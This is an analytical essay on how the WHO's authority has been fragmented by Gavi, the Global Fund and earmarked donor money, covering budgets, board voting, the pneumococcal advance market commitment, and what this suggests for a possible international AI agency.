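# The fragmentation of global health governance around the WHO, and what it suggests for an AI agency

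## The WHO, the organisations around it, and the question for AI

Global health governance consists of the organisations, rules and funds that governments and others use to deal with health problems that cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), a specialised agency of the United Nations based in Geneva, has been its formal centre since 1948. Since the late 1990s, governments and private foundations have set up other organisations alongside it, including Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. These organisations brought new money, but there has been a long debate over whether they weakened the WHO. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers have debated since at least 2018 whether the world needs a single international organisation for AI.

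### What the WHO can and cannot do

Sixty-one states signed the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) in New York, and it took effect on 7 April 1948. It gives the WHO twenty-two functions, the first of which is to act as "the directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work".

The WHO's governing body is the World Health Assembly, where delegates of all member states meet every year. The Assembly sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the secretariat. Each state has one vote, whatever its population or contribution. Treaties, constitutional amendments and formal agreements with other intergovernmental bodies need two-thirds of the votes cast, and most other decisions need a simple majority. A board of 34 health specialists, designated by elected member states, prepares the Assembly's work and carries out its decisions.

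The Assembly can make rules in three ways, and they differ in how far they bind.

- It can adopt a treaty on any health matter. The treaty binds only those states that then accept it through their own procedures, although every member must act on the question within eighteen months and give reasons if it does not accept in that time. The Assembly used this power in May 2025 for the Pandemic Agreement, which cannot yet open for signature.
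- It can adopt regulations on five subjects, including quarantine, the naming of diseases and the safety of medicines in international trade. Here the default runs the other way: regulations bind every member that does not reject them, or enter a reservation, before a deadline.
- It can make recommendations on anything within its field. Members must report each year on what they did about them, but they need not follow them.

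The International Health Regulations are the main use of the second power. They go back to sanitary rules of 1951, and the Assembly rewrote them in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. The 2005 text stood largely unchanged until the 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025. It obliged states to build the capacity to detect outbreaks, to report those that might spread abroad and to respond to them. It let the Director-General use unofficial information as well as government reports and, with the advice of an emergency committee, declare a "public health emergency of international concern". After a declaration, as *From security to solidarity* points out, the Director-General could issue only non-binding recommendations. The 2005 text also let states add their own health measures, and it set up no body to check compliance.

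States used that freedom from the start. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that several members did not follow the recommendations issued with the first declaration, made in April 2009 over swine flu. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments imposed strict travel and trade measures against the WHO's advice, as *A decade of China's health silk road* recounts. The same article cites an estimate that only about a third of countries could assess, detect and respond to health emergencies as the regulations require. Defiance therefore explains only part of the poor compliance, since a government without laboratories cannot report outbreaks it fails to detect, even under threat of a penalty.

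The WHO can in any case impose almost no penalties. Its constitution provides for no fines, inspections or trade measures. The only sanction is that the Assembly can suspend a member's vote and services if the member fails to pay its dues, or in other exceptional circumstances. The organisation gives technical help when a government asks for it, and emergency aid when a government asks for or accepts it. Disputes over what the constitution means can go to the International Court of Justice.

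Events in 2026 showed that this sanction has little effect on a large state. In January the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal, having already stopped its funding and recalled its personnel. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform among the reasons. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the year, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. It did not pay the dues, and in May the Assembly moved to suspend its vote, although the United States already considered itself no longer a member. Argentina has also given notice, but it had made no such reservation, and the Assembly declined to recognise its departure,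 Health Policy Watch reported.

### The organisations beside it

The fullest recent survey is *Mapping the Global Health Landscape* (Kates and Wexler, 2026), which the American research organisation KFF published in September. It describes fourteen bodies, including the WHO, but leaves out national aid agencies, private foundations and regional development banks, and does not judge performance. Kates sits on the Global Fund's board. The table below draws on this survey. UNOPS is the United Nations office that runs projects and administration for other bodies.

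| Organisation | Founded | Kind | Task | Who votes on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 1948 | Member-state | Health in general | 193 states, one vote each |
| UNICEF | 1946 | Member-state | Children's rights and needs, including health | 36 states |
| United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) | 1967 | Member-state | Reproductive and maternal health | 36 states |
| UNAIDS | 1996 | Member-state | HIV | 22 states |
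| World Bank, IBRD | 1944 | Member-state | Loans, mainly to middle-income countries | 189 states, weighted votes |
| World Bank, IDA | 1960 | Member-state | Grants and cheap loans to low-income countries | 189 states, weighted votes |
| Gavi | 2000 | Independent partnership | Vaccines | 27: 5 donor and 5 recipient governments, WHO, UNICEF, World Bank, Gates Foundation, 2 vaccine industry, 1 civil society, 1 research institute, 9 independents |
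| Global Fund | 2002 | Independent partnership | HIV, tuberculosis, malaria | 20: 8 donor governments, 7 developing countries, 3 civil society, 1 foundations, 1 private sector |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | 2017 | Independent partnership | Developing vaccines against epidemic threats | 12: 4 investors, 8 independents |
| RBM Partnership | 1998 | Hosted by UNOPS | Coordination on malaria | Up to 23: 9 affected countries, 5 investors, WHO, others |
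| Stop TB Partnership | 2000 | Hosted by UNOPS | Tuberculosis | 26: 6 affected countries, 4 donors, 7 civil society, WHO, Global Fund, others |
| Unitaid | 2006 | Hosted by the WHO | Cheaper and newer medicines and tests | 13: 8 states, African Union, 2 civil society, 1 foundation, WHO |
| Global Financing Facility (GFF) | 2015 | Hosted by the World Bank | Health of women, children and adolescents | 11: 7 governments, 3 foundations, World Bank |
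| Pandemic Fund | 2022 | Hosted by the World Bank | Preparing countries for pandemics | 21: 9 donors, 9 recipient countries, 2 civil society, 1 foundation |

Only governments vote in the six member-state bodies, all of which are more than fifty years old except UNAIDS. The eight partnerships all date from 1998 or later, and they share power with people who have no vote in the older bodies. Civil society groups hold voting seats on seven of the eight partnership boards, ranging from one seat in 27 at Gavi to seven in 26 at Stop TB. At the eighth, the GFF, they sit only on an advisory group.

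The three independent partnerships have their own rules and operate outside the United Nations system. A hosted partnership is not a separate legal entity and must follow some of its host's policies, but the host's control over decisions varies. The World Bank chairs the committee that governs the GFF, but at the Pandemic Fund it only administers the money, and a separate board governs. Unitaid is legally part of the WHO, but the WHO has only one of the thirteen votes on its board.

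The WHO's constitution makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health work, but it has only one vote on the boards of Gavi, RBM, Stop TB and Unitaid, and attends those of the Global Fund and CEPI without a vote. The constitution binds the WHO's member states but not the boards of other organisations, even where the same governments sit on them.

Several of the newer bodies are vertical initiatives, also called "global health initiatives" in the literature. These are organisations or programmes that focus on one disease or one kind of product and have their own money, rules and board. Gavi and the Global Fund are the largest, and most of the argument is about them.

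### Five functions

A list of fourteen bodies makes the field look more crowded than it is, because they do different kinds of work. Kates and Wexler sort that work by function. Five of their categories matter for the argument:

- Setting norms, or the normative function, means issuing standards, guidelines and rules. The WHO leads, and UNAIDS, UNICEF and UNFPA add guidance in their own fields.
- Surveillance means gathering data on disease and health across the world. The same four organisations do it.
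- Financing countries means giving grants or loans for health programmes. Gavi, the Global Fund, the GFF, the Pandemic Fund and the two arms of the World Bank do this.
- Buying and market shaping means using pooled demand, long contracts or purchase guarantees to lower prices and draw in suppliers. Gavi, the Global Fund, Stop TB, Unitaid, UNICEF and UNFPA are active here.
- Technical assistance means expert help to governments and health services. It is the most common function, with nine bodies involved, but Gavi and the Global Fund mainly pay others to provide it, UN agencies included.

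The survey's sixth category is research and development, which is a main function of only one body, CEPI. Other lists divide the work differently. For instance, WHO's *Reforming the global health architecture* treats humanitarian emergency response as a separate function.

The WHO sets norms, runs surveillance and gives technical assistance. It gives countries little financing and does not shape markets. Financing and market-shaping involve the large sums. In 2025 the Global Fund paid out $4.0 billion to countries and Gavi $2.8 billion. The functions depend on one another. For a routine childhood vaccine in a poor country, the WHO issues the guidance, Gavi pays most of the bill, the country contributes, and UNICEF usually buys the vaccine.

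### One AI agency or several bodies

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) apply political scientists' terms for such arrangements to AI. They define fragmentation as a patchwork of international organisations that work on one issue area but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Under centralisation, a single umbrella body has authority over the issue. Centralisation is a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised under the World Trade Organization and environmental policy much less so. They borrow a definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge. A regime complex is a network of three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and interactions that may cause problems. They note that "fragmentation" sounds critical and "decentralisation"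 sounds approving, and try to use such terms neutrally. Global health is a regime complex by this definition. Although the WHO's constitution describes it as a directing authority, in practice there is no agreed ranking among the members of the complex.

For AI, the question is whether governments should create one agency or several bodies with separate tasks. A single international agency would have authority over AI safety rules, their monitoring, or both. Separate bodies might instead handle technical standards, the monitoring of dangerous systems, and help for poorer countries. This division is an inference from the health functions above; Cihon and colleagues do not propose it. They compare the options in general terms and argue that a single body would have more political weight and would spare states and civil society the cost of attending many forums. But it would also be slow to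 set up, open to capture by the industry it oversees, and under pressure to weaken its rules to attract members. A badly designed body that governments could not later replace might be worse than fragmentation. Most of their evidence comes from trade and environmental treaties. They cite the WHO as an example of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, but their argument does not draw on the growth of the funds around it.

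### Three readings of the health case

What health adds to that evidence depends on how one reads its history, and the WHO's own account can support more than one reading. The WHO credits the present system with averting an estimated 75 million deaths from vaccine-preventable diseases since 2000, 25 million from HIV and 13 million from malaria, but also describes it as fragmented, duplicative and competitive. The estimates cover the system as a whole, so they do not show which organisations averted the deaths.

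One reading is that the funds weakened the WHO. Seitz (2026) argues in *The battle for global health supremacy* that many of them grew out of the priorities of individual donor countries, widened their mandates and now compete with the WHO for money and influence. Seitz adds that national health authorities have to satisfy all of them. The WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* also attributes fragmentation and duplication to the growing number of health organisations, though it puts this more mildly.

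A second reading is that the funds did what the WHO could not. They finance countries and shape markets, two functions that the WHO largely lacks, and they gave votes to people who have no seat in the Assembly. But the division of functions alone does not show whether this reading or the first is right. The WHO may lack those functions because it was never suited to them, or because donors chose to put their money elsewhere.

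The third reading holds that governments' interests decided the outcome, regardless of how the system was structured. Cihon and colleagues raise this possibility for AI, warning that centralisation may solve the wrong problem because the real one may be geopolitical. They suggest that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund may simply have formalised the power of the states behind them. Seitz, though critical of the funds, also offers support for this reading. She doubts that large donor countries with strong pharmaceutical industries, such as Germany, want a WHO with more authority to set norms. When the Assembly launched a reform of the whole system in May 2026, its member states adopted a mandate that excludes mergers and changes to any organisation's remit, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Advances Global Health Architecture Reform*.

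## The case that the new funds weakened the WHO

People who think the funds weakened the WHO do not usually deny that the funds achieved a lot. Sridhar and Woods (2013), in *Trojan Multilateralism*, call the spread of vertical initiatives "highly successful". They worry about work that the funds rely on but do not do themselves: making rules such as the International Health Regulations, monitoring disease worldwide, and giving governments a place to act together in a crisis. Drawing money and staff away from this work could therefore harm the funds too.

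In *A pandemic of voluntarism*, a sharper critique from civil society, Seitz (2023) argues that since the late 1990s governments have moved central tasks of health policy, and the money for them, out of the WHO and into partnerships where it is one partner among many. Seitz also reports that governments of poorer countries have long complained that large donor states and the financing bodies set the priorities. At the Assembly in May 2026, the poorest countries warned against cutting the WHO's technical capacity, especially at country level (Think Global Health, 2026).

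### How donors' choices reach the WHO

The argument starts with a donor government's choice of where to send its money. A government that pays more into the WHO's common budget still has only one vote in the Assembly, but one that pays into the Global Fund can hold or share a donor seat on a far smaller board. Sridhar and Woods analyse this choice with principal-agent theory, which studies how someone who delegates a task can get the person doing it to act as they wish. They argue that the funds give donors more control. A fund has to show results before each replenishment, the round in which donors pledge money for the next few years, whereas members owe the WHO their dues however it performs. The outside experts who judge applications to the Global Fund report to its board. At the WHO, the Director-General appoints the expert panels and receives their reports, so the staff know more than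 any single government does.

Donors also had a less self-interested reason to prefer the funds, since they could see what the funds did with their money. When the British government reviewed 43 multilateral organisations in 2011, it rated only two as strong on transparency, and both were global funds. It noted that the WHO had no formal disclosure policy.

In 2025 the Global Fund paid out more than the WHO's entire revenue of $3.1 billion. This is weak evidence on its own, since medicines for millions of people cost more than guidelines, and the WHO might never have received the money. Changes in the WHO's own budget are stronger evidence. Sridhar and Woods report that its two-year budget grew from $1.6 billion in 1998–99 to $4.2 billion in 2008–09, while the share from outside the regular budget rose from 49% to 77%. Donors decided how the WHO would use that share. Sridhar and Woods call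 this "Trojan multilateralism" because gifts to an international organisation bring in the goals of individual donors. In 2008–09 the WHO put 25% of its regular budget into infectious diseases and 8% into non-communicable ones such as cancer and heart disease, a split that Sridhar and Woods consider roughly in line with the actual burden of disease. For the donors' money, the shares were 60% and 3.9%.

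Sridhar and Woods warn that expertise will concentrate in the areas donors favour and decline elsewhere, while the donors' projects draw on knowledge built up through decades of core funding. They do not measure this effect, but events in 2025 give the warning some support. Think Global Health reports that the WHO's workforce shrank by nearly 10%, to 8,569, and that the organisation gave up direct scientific leadership of some clinical trial platforms, including those for tuberculosis. However, the main cause was the loss of a large government donor, not competition from a fund.

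The WHO has to seek grants whose purpose others have set, including some from the funds themselves. Gavi gave it $258 million in 2024, almost all for specified purposes. Seitz concludes that the WHO is now often more of an implementing and service organisation than a governing one. The Gavi grants could also be seen as a sensible division of labour, in which the fund pays the WHO for its expertise. The criticism is persuasive if the grant-funded work crowds out work its members asked for.

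Sridhar and Woods do not conclude that donors control the WHO. Its staff keep their advantage in information, and its six regional offices are hard to direct from Geneva because the countries of each region elect their directors. But donors can sometimes use a discretionary part of a budget to influence the whole. In the late 1970s, the World Bank promised not to lend to Vietnam because the United States might otherwise have blocked money for IDA, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries. IDA has historically accounted for only about a quarter of the Bank's lending. Third World Network, a civil-society organisation, points to other channels of influence at the WHO, including secondments, lobbying, consultancy work and senior appointments, so the size of a donor's contribution is an imperfect guide to its influence.

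### Dues and earmarks in the budget

The WHO has two main sources of income. Assessed contributions are the dues that each member state owes, according to its wealth and population, and the WHO can spend them on the priorities its members agree on. Voluntary contributions are everything that states, foundations and others give beyond dues. The WHO has full discretion over core voluntary contributions and partial discretion over thematic ones. Specified contributions are earmarked, or tied to a particular programme and deadline. They made up 87% of all voluntary contributions in 2022–23.

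By 2025 the WHO had less control over its money. Think Global Health reports that 83% of its $3.1 billion in revenue was voluntary and 13% came from dues. About $2.5 billion of the voluntary money supported the programme budget, and only 8% of that was flexible or thematic. Together with the dues, this flexible or thematic money came to roughly $600 million, so the WHO had some freedom over about a fifth of its revenue.

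WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) lists what each donor gave and for what. The table below shows its data for seven of the large contributors.

| Contributor, 2024 | Voluntary contributions ($ million) | Of which to the most flexible account |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 447.0 | 0 |
| Gates Foundation | 320.9 | 0 |
| Gavi | 257.8 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 239.6 | 189.3 |
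| Germany | 161.1 | 18.8 |
| European Commission | 151.1 | 0 |
| European Investment Bank | 132.3 | 0 |

The United Kingdom provided about two-thirds of the $277 million in that account, so a change in British policy could remove most of it. The table also complicates the case against the funds, because governments did not need the example of Gavi or a private foundation to attach conditions to their money. Member states earmarked more than three-quarters of their voluntary contributions, and the largest of them put nothing into the flexible account.

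Voluntary money is also volatile. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO donors in 2023* (2024), the total fell from $3.6 billion in 2022 to $2.7 billion in 2023.

Member states have recognised the problem and agreed in 2022 to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. Dues covered only 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21. Members then approved a 20% rise for 2024–25 and, as WHO (2025) announced, another 20% for 2026–27. The second rise adds $90 million a year, MyJoyOnline reports. According to APAnews' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis*, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus has said that the recent cuts would have been catastrophic without the two rises.

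Dues are still some way short of the target. For 2024–25 the WHO lowered the dues it expected from $1,148 million to $887 million. If the second rise adds a fifth to that reduced sum, dues would cover about a quarter of the $4.2 billion budget for 2026–27. Part of this apparent progress comes from cutting that budget from the original $5.3 billion. In 2025 the United States and 46 other states also did not pay what they owed within the year.

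### The Gates Foundation's part

Critics name the Gates Foundation more often than any other donor. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues (2025) rank it third among contributors of health aid in 2024, behind the United States and Germany. In 2005 Bill Gates became the first person from outside a government or international organisation to address the World Health Assembly.

The most detailed evidence on the foundation's role at the WHO comes from a study of all 640 grants, worth $5.5 billion, that it made to the organisation between 2000 and 2024. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* (2025) summarises the results. Almost 60% of the money went to polio and more than half to vaccine programmes and related projects, two categories that overlap. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide, and 0.7% went to strengthening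 health systems. The foundation supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023.

These figures show that the foundation has narrow interests, which it does not hide. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* notes that the foundation calls polio eradication a top priority. The figures do not show that the foundation overrode the members. The Assembly approves the programme budget, which includes a separate segment for polio. The problem is that the WHO can do a great deal on polio but much less on other things its members also want. The study places much of the blame on the member states, which for four decades failed to raise dues in line with the WHO's needs.

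### A vote that the organisation cannot carry out

Earmarking can stop a decision from being carried out even when no one opposes it. In an invented example, an organisation has a budget of 100 and four programmes, A to D, and its members vote to give each programme 25. But donors have earmarked 40 for A and 40 for B, which leaves only 20 in flexible funds, too little to give C and D 25 each.

| Programme | Members' vote | Earmarked | Flexible | Actual budget |
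|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 25 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best the managers can do is give all the flexible money to C and D, which need 50 between them and receive 20. A and B have 30 more than the members voted for, and the managers may not move it. The organisation has raised its whole budget, so the shortfall does not show in its total income. To carry out the vote, it would need at least as much flexible money as the members assigned to the programmes that donors ignore, here 50.

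In 2025 the WHO reported that its funding fell $210 million short of its approved 2024–25 budget, but that its operational deficit was $581 million, including $317 million for the salaries of staff already in post. It attributed the difference mainly to tight restrictions on how most of the available money could be spent, which meant that a surplus in one programme could not pay for staff in another.

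### What a network study adds

If earmarking works this way, the pattern of payments should show it. In a study published in the *McGill Journal of Global Health*, Santos Domínguez and Ballesteros Pérez (2026) looked for evidence of this in the WHO's published data for five two-year budgets. For each budget, they built a network in which donors and programme areas are nodes and payments from donors to programmes are ties. They then measured how cohesive each network was, using density, modularity and clustering. Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Modularity is higher when a network splits into groups with many ties inside them and few between them. Clustering measures how often two neighbours of a node are also tied to each other.

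| Budget | Nodes | Separate pieces | Density | Modularity | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 636 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| 2018–19 | 624 | 123 | 0.008 | 0.466 | 0.050 |
| 2020–21 | 999 | 546 | 0.004 | 0.339 | 0.012 |
| 2022–23 | 596 | 121 | 0.013 | 0.350 | 0.014 |
| 2024–25 (to March 2025) | 564 | 126 | 0.012 | 0.352 | 0.018 |

Santos Domínguez and Ballesteros Pérez conclude that the pandemic brought in new donors without making the system more cohesive, and that cohesion did not recover afterwards. They also find that funding patterns have become more persistent from one budget to the next. In the theory of critical transitions, which studies how complex systems lose resilience before an abrupt change, such persistence can be a warning sign.

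The results support only part of this. The network did break into many more pieces and stayed that way, although the jump from 2 to 123 came before the pandemic. Modularity also remained above its first value. But density has been higher since the pandemic than in 2016–17, which does not fit a general loss of cohesion. The persistence measure rests on five observations, and the study reports a value even for the first period, which has no earlier period to compare with.

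The clustering measure has a further problem. If ties run only from donors to programmes, three nodes cannot form a triangle unless one of them counts as both a donor and a programme, so the method itself keeps clustering close to zero. But the study relies on low clustering to reject a more favourable explanation, that donors were specialising in what they do best.

Santos Domínguez and Ballesteros Pérez say their study cannot establish causes. They also left out payments to WHO headquarters, about 30% of funding, because a hub that large would have dominated the results. The study somewhat supports the view that money reaches the WHO through separate channels, but it cannot show that Gavi or the Global Fund created them, since it covers only the WHO's own finances and begins more than a decade after both funds did.

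### Who decides on the boards of the funds

The other half of the case concerns who gained the power that the WHO is said to have lost. In *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism*, Lambin, Yeates and colleagues (2025) found that Gavi, the Global Fund and the GFF did reasonably well on expertise and attention to results, but that all three fell short on democratic legitimacy. They judged the funds by two international agreements on aid, the Paris Declaration of 2005 and the Busan Partnership of 2011, under which developing countries should set their own priorities and donors and recipients should answer to each other. They reviewed the literature and interviewed eight current or former fund officials and seven outside experts.

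Representation differs between the funds. At the GFF, recipient countries can vote only if they also contribute money; otherwise they have an advisory role. Gavi's board decides by consensus, which Lambin and colleagues consider the most progressive arrangement of the three. But one Gavi official told them that health ministers who represented a whole region often spoke only about their own country, because they lacked the money to represent the region effectively. Gavi now pays for some support. A single civil-society seat on its board represents more than 4,000 organisations.

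The Global Fund's board has a donor bloc and a recipient bloc, and contentious decisions need the consent of both. Lambin and colleagues object that donors, including foundations and companies, can in effect veto what recipient countries want. But the rule also prevents donors from outvoting those countries, which a simple majority rule would not.

The Gates Foundation launched Gavi with an initial commitment of $750 million, has a permanent seat on its board, and was sole chair of the GFF's governing group until 2019. People outside the boards have few ways to challenge their decisions. Lambin and colleagues found no published procedure for doing so at Gavi or the GFF. The Global Fund lets those it audits or investigates respond to the findings, but citizens of recipient countries cannot use that process to contest the board's decisions.

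Fifteen interviews are a small base, and Lambin and colleagues did not assess whether the funds improved health or apply the same test to the WHO. The WHO would do better formally, because every member has an equal vote in the Assembly, but those votes fully direct only the dues and the small part of voluntary money that comes without conditions. A poor country therefore has an equal vote on only a small part of the WHO's money, and little influence over the much larger sums at the funds. This is the critics' main objection, and it does not depend on showing that the funds took money from the WHO.

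### Whether the money was additional

Whether the funds and earmarked grants weakened the WHO financially depends on what donors would otherwise have done with the money. Defenders argue that donors gave much of it only because they could choose how it was used.

Without donors, the invented organisation would have only its flexible 20, or 5 for each programme. Once donors cover A and B, the managers can give C and D 10 each. Earmarking therefore makes the members' vote impossible to carry out, but it also doubles the budgets of the neglected programmes. Now suppose the donors would have given 40 of their 80 without conditions if the organisation had refused earmarked gifts. It would then have had 60, or 15 for each programme, so earmarking leaves C and D with 5 less each. C and D lose from earmarking only if donors would have given more than 20, a quarter of their money, without conditions.

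The WHO's accounts partly support the defenders' reply that the new money was additional. The figures from Sridhar and Woods imply that the regular budget rose from about $840 million in 1998–99 to $960 million in 2008–09, before adjusting for inflation, while donors' contributions rose from $800 million to $3.3 billion. The new money therefore did not replace the old in cash terms. On the same figures, a smaller share of donors' money than of the regular budget went to non-communicable diseases in 2008–09, but the amount was larger, about $127 million against $77 million. The Gates Foundation is probably the clearest case of additional money, because it is not a member and owes no dues. Only 6.4% of its grant money between 2000 and 2024 went to the WHO, so it had many other places to spend.

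Although totals rose, governments might have agreed to higher dues if these options had not existed. Seitz notes that dues had been essentially frozen since 1993, before Gavi or the Global Fund existed, so the funds cannot have started the freeze, but they may have made it easier to prolong. She also argues that the partnerships attracted little of the private money they had promised, with the Gates Foundation as one of the few exceptions. Programmes C and D also gain only if managers are free to move flexible money to them. The WHO describes its dues partly as a way to attract more voluntary contributions, and dues spent this way may end up supporting the donors' projects.

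Comparing donors over time would give better evidence. The new money was partly a substitute if governments that began paying into the funds, or into earmarked grants, then gave the WHO less unrestricted money than similar governments that did not. It was more likely additional if their unrestricted giving continued as before. Neither Sridhar and Woods nor Seitz makes this comparison. The staged rise in dues up to 2030–31 offers another test. If states cut their voluntary contributions by about as much as their dues go up, that would suggest earmarked gifts had been replacing dues. The aid cuts of 2025 will make the totals hard to interpret, so researchers would have to follow each donor separately.

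## The case that the new funds did what the WHO could not

Defenders of the funds would judge the system more by how many people it keeps alive than by how much control the WHO has over its money. Vaccination rates in poor countries had stopped rising in the 1990s, before Gavi existed. In their view, an organisation with one task, its own money and a small board could act where the World Health Assembly could not. Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, made this case in January 2026 in the World Economic Forum's *Multilateral paralysis is harming global health*. She used the term "minilateralism" for coalitions of willing partners that pursue one mission, and recommended copying Gavi's model where possible. Nishtar has an obvious interest in this argument, but some scholars with no fund to defend also hold a version of it.

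### Why health did not stall

Gridlock theory is a political science account of why states find it increasingly hard to solve shared problems together. It has four causes: more states have the power to block an agreement, the problems have become more complex, old institutions resist change, and organisations have multiplied. In *Gridlock, Innovation and Resilience in Global Health Governance*, Held, Kickbusch and colleagues found all four in health. But they argue that the growing number of powerful states and organisations changed the field without halting it.

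Their explanation relies on the idea of a polycentric system, in which several independent centres of power have partly overlapping tasks. If one centre is slow, another can act. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) led the first response while the WHO hesitated. For HIV, new funds, foundations and national aid programmes together expanded access to treatment. New organisations also gave a voice to people whom governments had left out, and campaigners from Brazil, India, South Africa and Thailand helped shift the response towards cheap generic medicines. Held and colleagues add that the field reviews itself unusually often. For example, the Global Fund changed its governance in 2011 after an outside panel examined it.

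Held and colleagues draw on documents and 40 interviews about HIV, Ebola and antibiotic resistance. In 80% of the HIV interviews, people described the new organisations as a way around a slow or blocked WHO. Most interviewees were senior figures in Geneva and other capitals, and Held and colleagues acknowledge that the picture may differ at country or district level. A few interviewees saw the new bodies as a deliberate attempt by Western donors to limit the WHO, which is close to the critics' view. The Ebola example also supports a narrower point than it seems to, because MSF is a charity that treats patients and has little in common with a fund like Gavi. Held and colleagues leave open how far the innovations improved health. Judging that requires looking at how the two large funds work and what happened in the countries they funded.

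### How Gavi buys vaccines

A poor country that buys vaccines alone buys small amounts and may not be able to pay next year, so manufacturers have little reason to build factories for it. Gavi combines the demand of dozens of such countries, adds donors' money, and has UNICEF buy for all of them. A government applies for support for a particular vaccine, and Gavi reviews the application. Only countries below an income threshold qualify. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) reports that the threshold was $1,000 per head until 2011 and had reached $1,580 by 2018.

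Governments pay part of the price, and their share rises with national income. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes the 2010 rules. The poorest countries paid $0.20 per dose. Countries in the middle group started at $0.20 and paid 15% more each year, reaching about $0.40 after five years. Countries whose income had risen above Gavi's limit had five years to move, in equal steps, to the full price, which was $3.50 for pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi calls this move transition, and others call it graduation.

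Graduation is a hard test of the model, because a programme that collapses once donors leave has achieved less than it seemed to. Preliminary calculations by Jaupart and colleagues suggest that vaccination rates slipped in the short run when countries lost support, though by less than Gavi had raised them. Immunization Economics' *Most countries successfully maintained or further improved key outcomes* describes a study with a better result. The study used synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted mix of others, and found that most countries did at least as well after graduation as the comparison predicted. Countries whose vaccination rates were already unstable or falling before they had to pay in full may be exceptions.

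The Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as the WHO's regional office for the Americas, has run a joint purchasing fund for vaccines since 1977, so pooled buying alone did not require a new organisation. Gavi added a large amount of donors' money and a willingness to sign contracts that would change what manufacturers built.

### A purchase guarantee in numbers

The best-known of these contracts is the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. It addresses the hold-up problem. A firm has to build its factory before it knows what price it will get. Once the factory is built, buyers can press for a price that covers the cost of making each dose but not the cost of the factory. A firm that foresees this builds too little capacity or none at all.

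Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to solve this problem. A firm that joined agreed to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a top-up of $3.50 a dose on the first doses it sold, which brought the early price to $7. Its share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of Gavi's target of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%, and so could earn up to $225 million each in top-ups.

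The following example uses these terms, with costs that Snyder and colleagues assume in their model. The firm spends $4 on factory capacity for each dose it can make in a year, or $120 million in all. Making each dose costs another $3.50, so sales at $3.50 don't help cover the cost of the factory. The firm thinks countries are equally likely to want all its doses or none.

With the top-up alone, the firm earns $225 million above its production costs if the demand appears and nothing if it does not. The average is $112.5 million, which is less than the cost of the factory. UNICEF then guarantees to buy 20% of the promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. Those 13.5 million doses, at $7 each, bring in about $47 million above production costs even if the demand does not appear.

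| Terms (profit or loss in $ million) | Countries want every dose | Countries want none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 per dose, no top-up | −120 | −120 | −120 |
| Top-up of $225 million | +105 | −120 | −7.5 |
| Top-up and UNICEF guarantee | +105 | −73 | +16 |

A firm that decides by the average outcome builds only in the last case. The sums ignore interest, but the order stays the same at 5% a year. The firm then loses about $16 million on average without the guarantee and gains about $6 million with it. UNICEF pays for unwanted vaccine only if the demand does not appear. Snyder and colleagues get the same result in their fuller model, where a guarantee of this size raises supply from nothing to the full 200 million doses a year. They think the buyers should carry this risk because Gavi and its donors can do more than a manufacturer to help countries introduce a vaccine.

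The design of the top-up matters as much as its size. An early version would have let a single firm collect the whole $1.5 billion however few doses it supplied each year. In the model, that firm would supply only 55 million doses a year, because it could spend less on its factory and still receive all the money, only more slowly. Tying each firm's share to its promised supply removes that incentive.

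The $4 figure is the weak point, because GSK's factory in Singapore cost about $1.40 for each dose of yearly capacity. At that cost, the firm in the example would make a healthy average profit without any guarantee. Snyder and colleagues chose a higher figure because a firm with spare capacity may also have to accept lower prices from richer countries, but neither they nor Gavi could observe that loss. A buyer that does not know a firm's costs has to choose between paying too much and risking that the firm refuses.

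### Whether the commitment was worth its price

MSF thinks Gavi paid too much. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), MSF accepts that vaccine supply grew, but points out that $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, went to Pfizer and GSK. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to join, received $75 million, and only in 2020. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, so MSF sees little sign that the money sped up research. The two firms also expanded only as far as their contracts required. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

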